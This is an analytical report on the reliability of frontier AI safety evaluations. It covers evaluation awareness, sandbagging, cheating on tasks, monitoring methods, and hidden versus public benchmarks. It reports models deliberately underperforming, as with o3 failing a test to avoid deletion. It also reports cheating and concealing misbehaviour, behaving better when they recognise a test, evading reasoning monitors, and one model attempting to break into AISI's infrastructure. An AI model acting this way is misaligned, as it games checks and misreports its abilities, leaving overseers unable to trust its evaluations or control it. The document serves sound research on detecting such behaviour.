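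New laws could make vague limits more attractive. California's Senate Bill 53 requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Because the law enforces only the limits that companies choose to write down, it gives them a reason to write fewer limits and keep them vague. Just before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to comply with it, which defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. A $1 million fine is tiny for a frontier developer, though, so the law may not be the main reason for either Anthropic's thin document or xAI's missing numbers.

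### Do the results support the conclusions?

A broader criticism from 2025 is that companies published evaluation results and declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on most of its biological-weapons tests, yet OpenAI placed it just short of the danger threshold and didn't explain what result would have crossed it. Google DeepMind supported a similar conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro with six multiple-choice tests and no human comparison. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons without showing which results led to that judgment. Without such an explanation, a company can choose how to interpret its scores after seeing them.

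Companies have a partial defence. Answering exam questions is very different from making a weapon, so a model could beat experts on them and still give a novice little practical help. Companies also have reason to keep the details of weapons tests private. Bowen and colleagues discuss another possible reply, that a developer needs only one sound argument for safety, so the model's capability doesn't matter if the safeguards are reliable. None of this explains why a company couldn't say in advance what result would change its conclusion.

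xAI's recent reports show both an improvement and a new problem. For biology and chemistry, xAI accepts that Grok 4.20 matches or beats human baselines on several tests and relies on its filters, which is at least a clear argument that outsiders can check by attacking the filters. For hacking, it argues that Grok 4.20 doesn't exceed "the current frontier of capabilities" and so doesn't substantially increase risk. The score on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, had risen from 43% for Grok 4 to 53%. Measured against competitors, a model can always be acceptable as long as it isn't the best. If every company behind the leader reasoned this way, all of their models could become more dangerous each year without any of them reporting an increase in risk.

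Larger developers have gone further and published conclusions that count against them. OpenAI, for example, announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Anthropic's elicitation and OpenAI's use of outside testers. But in July 2026 no company received better than a C+ for risk assessment, and the institute was still asking OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for thresholds that outsiders could measure.

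### A release stopped by poor results

Developers sometimes act on bad scores at considerable cost, which is the strongest evidence against a cynical view of safety testing. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in internal tests. The company could have rerun the tests, released the model with an extra filter or reinterpreted its framework, and outsiders might never have known. It was still holding the model back when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*.

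We can't tell from one case how often this happens, because when a company persuades itself that a release is justified, there is no comparable event to count. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach, which made a bad release more damaging than usual. A model that the public can't use may still be running inside the company.

OpenAI's next decision about GPT-6.1 Astra will be more informative. If the company releases the model or a close successor, readers can ask whether it passed the tests the first version failed, with the same limits and at least as much effort from the testers. A pass on revised tests would be much harder to interpret.

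## Models that behave differently when tested

Even if a developer chooses its tests carefully and publishes every result, the scores may mislead because the model behaves differently when tested. People often confuse four kinds of such behaviour, which don't all move a score in the same direction.

| | What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | The model can tell a test from real use | None by itself |
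| Better behaviour under test | The model refuses harmful requests or follows rules more often than in real use | A behaviour test suggests too little risk |
| Sandbagging | The model does worse than it could | A capability test suggests too little risk |
| Cheating on the task | The model succeeds by a route the tester didn't intend | A capability test suggests too much risk, unless the tester catches it |

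O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 case of sandbagging. OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test that contained a note saying high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers but then submitted answers that earned a failing score. The researchers had planted the note, so the case is weak evidence of how often models sandbag in ordinary tests. A low score alone doesn't prove sandbagging, because a model that is trying also scores low when the tester makes too little effort.

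### Built by the maker or learned in training

The diesel cars in the Volkswagen emissions scandal had software that detected an emissions test and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites the scandal as a case in which the impulse to deceive came from people. Somebody wrote that software, so an investigator can look for it in the code and ask who ordered it.

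An AI developer could do much the same. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that secretly instructs its cybersecurity model to make mistakes when outsiders test it.

But a trained system can also come to behave differently under test without anyone planning it or building in a hidden device. Kovařík and colleagues describe a simulated robotic hand that was trained on human ratings to grasp an object. It learned instead to look as if it were grasping the object, which satisfied the raters just as well. In another experiment, researchers wanted to keep digital organisms from multiplying quickly, and checked how fast they replicated during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to multiply quickly except in those episodes.

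A developer can benefit from this behaviour without intending to. Suppose two candidate models fail only when they don't recognise a test. Model A fails in 4% of ordinary cases and recognises 20% of the developer's tests, so its measured failure rate is 3.2%. Model B fails in 6% of ordinary cases but recognises 60% of the tests, so its measured rate is 2.4%. A developer that releases the model with the better score will pick B, which fails 50% more often in ordinary use.

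Training on scenarios that resemble the safety tests can have the same effect. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a possible example. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI cautioned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have confounded the results. Some of the reduction may therefore not carry over to real use, though the study couldn't establish how much.

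In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested eleven openly downloadable models on more than 1,000 scenarios and detected risky behaviour at rates of 14% to 73%, depending on the model. Newer generations did much better than older ones. The researchers suggest that the newer models may be recognising the tests and adapting to them, but the scores would look the same if those models were simply safer.

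### Do models behave better when they recognise a test?

Fan and colleagues tried to measure the effect directly. They gave 17 models 313 forbidden requests, each combined with a role-playing jailbreak. They varied how much information the prompts gave about the test, from no cue at all to a description of its theme, scoring and possible consequences. Another AI model read the written reasoning and recorded whether it mentioned a test. In a check on 400 examples, its labels were correct 95% of the time.

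| Model | Safe answers: no cue → told of the test | Reasoning mentions a test: no cue → told |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% → 100% | 3% → 94% |
| Mistral Large | 3% → 78% | 0% → 74% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72% → 100% | 9% → 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% → 34% | 6% → 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% → 10% | 0% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5% → 5% | 0% → 0% |

Several large models behaved much more safely when told they were being tested, while the smallest ones barely changed. Fan and colleagues also report that models trained to reason at length recognised tests in 16% more cases than comparable models without that training, although the two DeepSeek models showed the opposite pattern.

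These results show how models respond when they are told about a test, which isn't quite the same as how they respond when they work it out themselves. A prompt that explains a safety test in detail may also act as a hint to refuse. Ordinary safety tests are more like the no-cue setting, in which DeepSeek-V3 mentioned a test in only 3% of cases. Stated recognition can therefore explain at most about 3 points of its 55% safety rate, though unstated recognition could explain more.

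OpenAI has since found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models respond to a warning or restriction during a long task, both in a test and in similar situations in real use. The real-use data came from anonymised records of the coding agent Codex, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

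The likely explanation is that the models misunderstood what the test was for. Infobae reports that when a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 23% of the time, presumably because it mistook the genuine warning for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen then found in an experiment that telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference to their success rate, but naming the right purpose raised it substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models from one company is a small sample.

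A more recent model does seem to change its behaviour when the prompt merely mentions a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in a scenario that offered a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). The work took a couple of days and covered only one scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative.

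Evaluation awareness therefore doesn't prove that a score is wrong, because a model may recognise a test and carry on as before. When Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 a record of its five latest test exchanges, it mentioned being tested in 92% of cases but still gave safe answers in only 7%. Awareness can even make a score more accurate. In reasoning reproduced by Kovařík and colleagues, Claude 3.7 considered failing a biology test on purpose because a high score would prevent its release, but then suspected that the real test was of its honesty and submitted the correct answers.

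A model's remark about being tested doesn't prove that it has recognized a test, because the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study made such remarks in 5% to 24% of real cases. To show that a score is wrong, a tester needs evidence that the model behaves differently when it classifies a situation as a test.

### Cheating on the task

In 2025 NIST, the American standards agency, explained why cheating undermines an evaluation. It counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule or didn't understand that it was cheating. If a model looks up the answer to a programming problem, the test no longer measures programming, and the result won't generalise to problems without a published answer. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair, because models that stick to the intended task score lower. NIST mentions that when the testing company Scale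 AI blocked models' access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own hacking tests, in which a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system without going beyond the scope of the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes an automated monitor that read the full record of each attempt and marked any action that was out of scope or against the rules. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but every model in the analysis tried to at least sometimes. The reported rates of cheating are lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

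More capable models weren't consistently more likely to cheat, so AISI infers that training details matter as well as ability. But an earlier study cited by NIST gave models deliberately impossible tasks and found that more capable models generally cheated more. The two studies used different tasks and models, so both results could be right.

In one accidentally unsolvable test, a model tried so persistently to get into AISI's infrastructure that it set off a security alert. AISI says that no information leaked, but that the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and believes, though it can't be certain, that no undetected cheating has inflated them.

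Cheating makes a model look more capable, so a developer that wants to stay below a danger threshold has no obvious reason to encourage it. But an evaluator that detects cheating has to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

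| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all the estimates are based on the same attempts by the same model. If a safety framework had set a limit of 50 hours, Sol would have been below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

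Each way of scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, when it may just have preferred the shortcut. Counting it as success treats exploiting a bug as proof of skill. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR's usual rule had the advantage of predating the results, but it gave the most reassuring number of the three.

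METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It concluded that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it.

### Ways to detect a difference

The most direct check is to give a model the same tasks in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks realistic. A difference in behaviour suggests that the test-like features matter. Finding no difference is less informative, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. The comparison also needs many prompts when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3%, a tester would need about 3,800 prompts of each kind.

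Testers can also read transcripts, including the model's written reasoning. This takes little effort and sometimes reveals exactly what happened, as with o3's chemistry test, but the transcript may leave out a lot. According to O'Brien, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A reader who relied on the disclosures would have thought awareness was declining. AISI also found that models often didn't mention cheating in their reasoning and, when asked about it afterwards, described it as wrong less than half of the time.

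Researchers with access to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns that go with deception or awareness of a test. They can also suppress such a pattern and see whether behaviour changes. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing one pattern linked to test awareness in Opus 4.6 moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The resulting rate was higher than the normal rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but lower than that of Sonnet 4.5. Random changes to the activations had much smaller effects, which makes it less likely that the intervention had simply damaged the model. The increase suggests that Opus 4.6's ordinary test results somewhat overstated how well it behaves. The comparison with older models is less clear, because they might also have behaved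 worse with the pattern suppressed.

To detect sandbagging, testers can train the model further on a few correct answers. If its score then rises by more than training on those examples could produce, the model probably had the ability already.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods in a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models. It trained two to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, so the researchers could confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits that might look suspicious. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

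In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labeling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but classified only two of the five correctly.

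| Approach | What Taylor and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and changing prompts | Unreliable, with many false alarms |
| Probes on internal activations | More promising, but also prone to false alarms and hard to interpret |
| Training on the same kind of test | One correct example restored full performance in every sandbagging model |
| Training on other tests, or against refusals | Ineffective |

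The successful method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because the extra training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too. That may be good enough for a decision about a capability threshold, since the developer needs to know what the model can do and can use the score after training without knowing why the earlier one was lower. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution.

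The game can't show how often any of these methods would work in practice. Random guessing would classify at most one of five models correctly about 19% of the time, so the poor first result could partly be bad luck. Both sandbagging models came from the same base model, and all the tests had clear right answers. Models trained to underperform unless given a password may be easier to restore to full performance than a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals.

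### How reliable are alignment assessments?

An alignment assessment is a developer's judgement of whether its model behaves as intended. It relies heavily on behaviour tests, so evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for it than for a capability test, where further training can recover hidden ability. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness has already influenced the results of behaviour tests. Their examples include work by Redwood Research on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

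Critics argue that developers measure models' awareness of being tested without estimating how it affects their conclusions. Anthropic reported that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

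The omission can leave the true rate of misbehaviour very uncertain. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts, and awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices in 43%. If awareness never affected whether the model misbehaved, the true rate is 2%. If it concealed misbehaviour in all of the 43%, the rate could be as high as 45%. If it caused the misbehaviour, for example because the model misunderstood the test, the rate could be zero. Neither extreme is likely. The 43% figure can't narrow the range, but testing the model with matched prompts or with awareness-related activations suppressed could.

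Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of OpenAI in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of evaluation awareness and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Because he expects tests to become more misleading over time, Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. His worry is reasonable, but Hsu and Arnesen's results show that greater evaluation awareness doesn't always improve a model's scores.

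Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe and that its methods for measuring this awareness are imperfect, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company is making its tests more realistic and intends to maintain other lines of argument so that its safety case doesn't depend on tests alone.

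OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, accepts that tests can overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour. OpenAI therefore combines them with observations from training and real use, and with AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. It also argues that the test in the study of warnings was useful for comparing models, even though it got the level of misbehaviour wrong, because models that scored better in the test tended to do better in real use. With six models, this is modest support. OpenAI acknowledges that the other kinds of evidence also have gaps, since monitors can miss failures and a model may notice that a simulated tool is artificial.

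METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but it was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such conduct. METR reasons that if fairly obvious misconduct comes to light, more dangerous tendencies such as systematic power-seeking probably would too. It credits OpenAI's monitoring of internal use, its openness about incidents, and its decision not to train models on their written reasoning, since such training could teach them to hide their intentions. METR could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

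The argument is sound but limited, because catching clumsy misconduct is weak evidence about careful misconduct. This also makes a very good alignment score hard to interpret, since the model may be safe or may have learned what the monitors look for. To tell which, an assessor would have to know what the developer rewarded in training. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post that also criticizes Anthropic, asks for outside confirmation that developers aren't training against their own alignment tests.

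METR agrees that testing a model before release can't settle whether it behaves differently when tested, unless the testers have deep access to the company's systems. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's task includes checking OpenAI's claim that training gave its models no incentive to subvert their safeguards.

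## Comparing public scores with hidden and altered tests

People without access to a company's systems can still check whether a model's good safety score extends beyond the published test. Many safety tests are public, so a developer can train on their questions, either deliberately or because the questions were in text it collected from the web. An outsider can write new questions of the same kind, keep them secret, and compare the model's scores on the two sets. A model that does much better on the public questions has probably learned something specific to those questions.

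The tester can also reword the public questions. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests, use openly suspicious phrases such as "commit identity theft" far more often than real attackers would. A model could score well by reacting to these phrases. If it refuses much less often after a tester removes them but keeps the harmful purpose, its original score partly measured its reaction to the phrases.

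### A worked example

Suppose a new model passes 98% of 500 public items and 91% of 500 hidden ones. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{500} + \frac{0.91 \times 0.09}{500}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 points. A gap of 7 points is five times as large, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. But the hidden items may simply be harder. To find out, the tester can run an older model that came out before the public test and so can't have trained on it.

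| | Public items | Hidden items | Gap (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 98% | 91% | 7 | 1.4 |
| Older model | 90% | 86% | 4 | 2.1 |
| Difference between the gaps | | | 3 | 2.5 |

The older model also does worse on the hidden items, by 4 points. Subtracting this leaves 3 points for the new model, with a standard error of 2.5. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in four, so the result isn't evidence of gaming. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, the tester would need about 2,700 items in each set. (Somewhat fewer might do, because both models answer the same items and the tester can compare them item by item.)

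The subtraction assumes that harder items lower every model's score by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one model is already close to 100%. The older model failed 50 public items and 70 hidden ones, or 1.4 times as many. If the hidden items raised every model's failures by that factor, the new model's 10 public failures would become 14. It failed 45 hidden items, an excess that would be very unlikely to arise by chance under this assumption. The tester should therefore choose the adjustment method before seeing the results or, better, make the two sets equally difficult so that no adjustment is needed.

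Even a clearly higher score on the public test than on hidden or altered versions wouldn't prove gaming. The developer may have collected the public questions in its training data by accident. The score would then be too high, but not because it is used to make decisions.

### Results from safety tests

The most careful attempt to match difficulty concerns TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, wrote a hidden counterpart to one part of it by hand, basing each new question on a randomly chosen original. They accepted the new set only once it had passed four checks:

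- Three models older than TruthfulQA did about equally well on both sets.
- The new questions were about as similar in meaning to the originals as the originals were to one another.
- A language model trained to tell the two sets apart was right 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.
- People who saw two original questions and a new one picked out the new one 31% of the time, when guessing would give 33%.

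They then tested 20 models. Some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions, and GPT-4 scored 11 points higher. This is good evidence that the public availability of the questions had inflated scores, though the difficulty check was rather weak. It relied on three older models, and the margin of error for two of them was 7 or 8 points. All three were also much less capable than GPT-4, so the check might have missed questions that are harder only for strong models.

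The results from Haimes and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that developers will game evaluations without proper oversight, because a gap between public and hidden scores doesn't show how the questions got into a model's training. They compared their results with another team's memory test, in which models had to fill in a missing answer from TruthfulQA word for word. Of the three models in both studies, Mistral 7B did so most often (15%) but had the smallest score inflation (8.5 points), while GPT-3.5 did so least often (10%) and had the largest (13.1 points). Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the comparison suggests that a memory test is a poor substitute for a hidden test.

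*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found much larger gaps in guard models, filters that classify requests as safe or unsafe before a chatbot answers them. The study tested ten filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The reported accuracy gaps between the two sets range from 6.5 to 57.2 points, and the largest belongs to Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate filter overall.

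Some of these gaps come from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a filter that let everything through would be right on 38% of the public prompts and 7% of the new ones. The published totals allow a rough correction:

| Filter | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful prompts blocked, public → new |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51% → 25% | about 22% → 19–27% |
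| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91% → 34% | about 90% → 29–36% |

LlamaGuard's gap disappears because it was bad at blocking harmful prompts of both kinds. Qwen3Guard's gap remains very large. But the new prompts also differed in kind from the public ones. A typical public prompt is an open request for a script to hijack someone's computer, while in one of the new prompts a supposed vendor asks how to access a company's database. Young wrote the new prompts himself and accepts that he may have favoured attacks he expected to work. He also had no filter that predated the public tests for comparison. The study shows that high public scores are a poor guide to performance against disguised requests, but it can't separate the effect of training on the test from that of the new prompts' greater difficulty.

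Random assignment would avoid both problems. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe an industry safety benchmark with 12,000 practice prompts that developers can use and 12,000 hidden ones that determine the official grade. Both sets come at random from one pool, so they should be equally difficult, and further prompts are in reserve to help detect overfitting. For a model that passes 98% of each set, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.2 points, small enough to detect a gap of one point easily. (It would be larger if many of the prompts were near-copies of one another.)

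In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained small, old models directly on the public test sets of HELM, a broad benchmark of language models. The models reached top rankings but did poorly on other material. The experiment shows that such cheating would work, but not that any developer has done it.

Hidden prompts are still fixed, and defences that score well against fixed attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to the defence. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that testers specify in advance how many attempts the attacker gets, which would at least prevent a developer from choosing the number after seeing the results.

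### Scores just inside a limit

An outsider who has only published safety scores could check whether they cluster just inside a release limit. Inspectors of English ambulance services used this method and found suspiciously many response times just inside the eight-minute target. About as many scores should fall just outside the limit as just inside it. If far more fall just inside, the limit is probably influencing the scores.

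Gaming is hard to detect this way because few scores fall near the limit. Suppose 40 model releases report the same test with the same limit, and six score within two points of it. If, without gaming, each of the six is equally likely to fall on either side of the limit, the chance that all six fall on the permitted side is 1 in 64, or 1.6%. The chance that at least five do is 11%, so by the usual 5% standard only six out of six would count as evidence of gaming.

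If developers game the test so that half of the models that would have narrowly failed narrowly pass instead, then on average three-quarters of the scores near the limit will be inside it. The chance that all six scores fall inside the limit is only $0.75^6$, or 18%, so the check would miss the gaming more than four times in five. Detecting the gaming 80% of the time would take about 23 scores near the limit, which at the same rate means more than 150 releases.

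Actual safety scores are harder to use than these invented ones. Companies choose different tests and limits, and many of the limits aren't numerical. xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty was an exception, but only a few published scores fell under it before the company dropped the number.

A developer that keeps improving its model until it meets the limit, and then turns to other work, will often score just inside it, so a cluster of scores there can also have an innocent cause. A hidden test could help distinguish this from gaming, because a real improvement should also appear on questions the developer hasn't seen.

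### Rewarding work that the test does not cover

A model can do equally well on public and hidden chat questions and still behave badly as an agent. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, uses game theory to examine whether secrecy could help with this problem too. It considers an evaluator who wants an AI model to do well at every task that matters to society, weighted by how much it matters. A task is anything that produces a score, from a single prompt to a whole benchmark. The evaluator and the developer each know about some of the tasks. These two sets may overlap, and there may be tasks that neither has thought of. The developer may know about dangers that the evaluator doesn't, because it runs its own private tests.

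The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. The developer then chooses the model it expects to score highest. Finally, the evaluator selects the tasks and publishes the result.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the score depends only on those tasks, so the developer gains nothing from work on others. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such test, there are circumstances in which the developer's best choice is not the best one for society. In their proof, they add an unlisted task that is exactly as important as each listed one, and suppose that a different model scores so highly on it that the gain outweighs everything on the list.

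This proves only that a published test can fail. If training for the listed tasks also improves performance on the unlisted ones, the harm may be small, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model when doing one kind of work makes the other easier.

Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list of tasks secret and picks one at random after the developer has chosen a model, so the developer has to guess what is on the list. Three tasks are equally important: safety in English chat, safety in Thai chat and safety as an agent. The evaluator has no test for Thai, but the developer doesn't know this and expects each task to be picked with the probability below.

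| Task | Value of one extra point, published list | Value of one extra point, secret list |
|---|---|---|
| English chat | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Agent | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Thai chat | 0 | 0.2 |

Because the list is secret, the developer thinks the evaluator may know more than it actually does, and so has a reason to work on Thai even though the evaluator couldn't have tested it. The random draw alone wouldn't achieve this, because a developer who knew that the list contained only English chat and agent tasks would ignore Thai however the evaluator chose between them.

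How well the method works depends on how closely the developer's expectations match what matters to society. Truong and colleagues prove that

$$\text{loss to society} \le 4B \times \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_f |\mu(f) - \pi(f)|$$

where $\mu(f)$ is the importance of task $f$, $\pi(f)$ is the probability the developer gives it, and $B$ is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on the same task. In the example, half the sum is 0.13, so the loss is at most $0.53B$. If the developer's expectations were exactly right, there would be no loss.

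### What repeated tests reveal

A score based on one task is very noisy, so an evaluator would normally use several tasks and repeat the test for each new model. But if the developer sees the tasks after each round, it gradually learns which tasks are used and can specialise in them.

Truong and colleagues calculate how much damage this could do. Let $|F|$ be the number of tasks that exist and $m$ the number revealed so far. The developer starts with a correct view of what matters and gives it as much weight as $|F|$ observations. After seeing $m$ tasks, its expectations are a weighted average:

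$$\pi = \frac{|F|}{m+|F|} \times \text{true importance} + \frac{m}{m+|F|} \times \text{share of tasks seen}$$

The distance between these expectations and true importance is therefore at most $m/(m+|F|)$, which gives

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{4Bm}{m+|F|}$$

With 400 tasks in existence and four revealed in each round, the bound grows as follows:

| Rounds | Tasks revealed ($m$) | Largest loss the bound allows |
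|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $0.04B$ |
| 10 | 40 | $0.36B$ |
| 25 | 100 | $0.80B$ |
| 34 | 136 | $1.01B$ |

The loss can't exceed $B$, so the bound is useful only while $4m/(m+|F|)$ is below 1, which requires $m < |F|/3$. Once the evaluator has revealed more than a third of the tasks, the bound doesn't rule out any outcome, though the test hasn't necessarily failed. A tighter version of the same argument replaces the 4 with a 2, which keeps the bound useful until $m$ reaches $|F|$.

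The evaluator can slow the leak by using fewer tasks each time, but this makes the scores less reliable. Truong and colleagues offer a formula for balancing leakage against reliability. Suppose there are 400 tasks, the evaluator corrects 10% of its list's bias in each round, and a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points. The formula then recommends about two tasks per round. The resulting score would have a standard error of about 21 points, which is far too large to decide whether a model is just above or below a limit. The formula gives this noise little weight because it counts the square of the error.

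Updating the list is a better remedy. An evaluator can use incident reports, user complaints and reviews of its own coverage to find neglected tasks and add them. If it does this faster than the developer learns the list, the developer's specialised knowledge goes out of date.

### The MMLU-Pro experiment and its assumptions

Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. They used the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills and how much each question depends on them. They took 400 questions as the full set of tasks. The simulation gave the evaluator information about only four of the skills, which left it with 90 usable questions. The simulated developer had a fixed budget, so improving one skill meant giving up some of another.

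With a published test, using more of the 90 questions didn't improve the developer's result for society. With a secret random test, a developer that knew about nearly all eight skills and had enough practice questions came close to the best possible result. A developer that knew about only a few skills did worse, and more practice questions didn't make up for it.

Over 200 rounds, the losses grew steadily if the evaluator never updated its list, and they grew faster when it revealed more questions each time. When it did update the list, the losses rose at first and then fell. The results were worst when the evaluator revealed many questions and updated slowly, which the researchers say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

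No developer took part in the experiment, and the questions test knowledge rather than safety. The simulation shows that the theory works when its assumptions hold, but several of them may fail for safety tests:

- The developer has to be unsure what the evaluator can test. In practice, evaluators publish papers and employ people who move between organisations. A company that runs the model on its own servers may also be able to record the hidden questions during the test.
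- A better score always reflects a real improvement at the task. This rules out a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.
- The developer wants the highest average score. A developer facing a release limit mainly wants to pass, which can reverse the result. Suppose the limit is 90% on whichever task the evaluator selects. A developer that spreads its effort and scores 85% on everything will always fail, while one that scores 95% on half the tasks and 60% on the rest will pass half the time. The random test would then encourage the narrow training it was supposed to prevent.

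Because of the last problem, random selection seems better suited to rankings and graded scores than to a single pass mark on one task. An evaluator that uses a pass mark could reduce the problem by selecting many tasks and requiring a pass on each, but this would reveal its list of tasks sooner.

A later simulation suggests that hidden tests could sometimes make scores more misleading. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) modelled a market with six AI developers, 51 customer groups and 13 benchmarks, using language models to make the decisions of companies, funders and a regulator. They measured the gap between each benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers who most needed the skills it tested. Replacing the public tests with private ones narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three.

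The gap widened when the private version gave more credit for skills that the developers already had. For example, the public version of a clinical benchmark mainly rewarded medical knowledge, while the private version gave more weight to general reasoning. Scores rose without making customers better off. This pattern disappeared when the private tests weighted skills exactly as the public ones did.

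The simulation provides little evidence of how developers would respond to secrecy. In runs where simple rules replaced the language models, 93–96% of the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights. Dave and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses, not as predictions about real markets. The findings do illustrate why a hidden test should measure the same thing as the public one, though this is hard for outsiders to confirm when they can't see the hidden test.

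### The cost of secrecy

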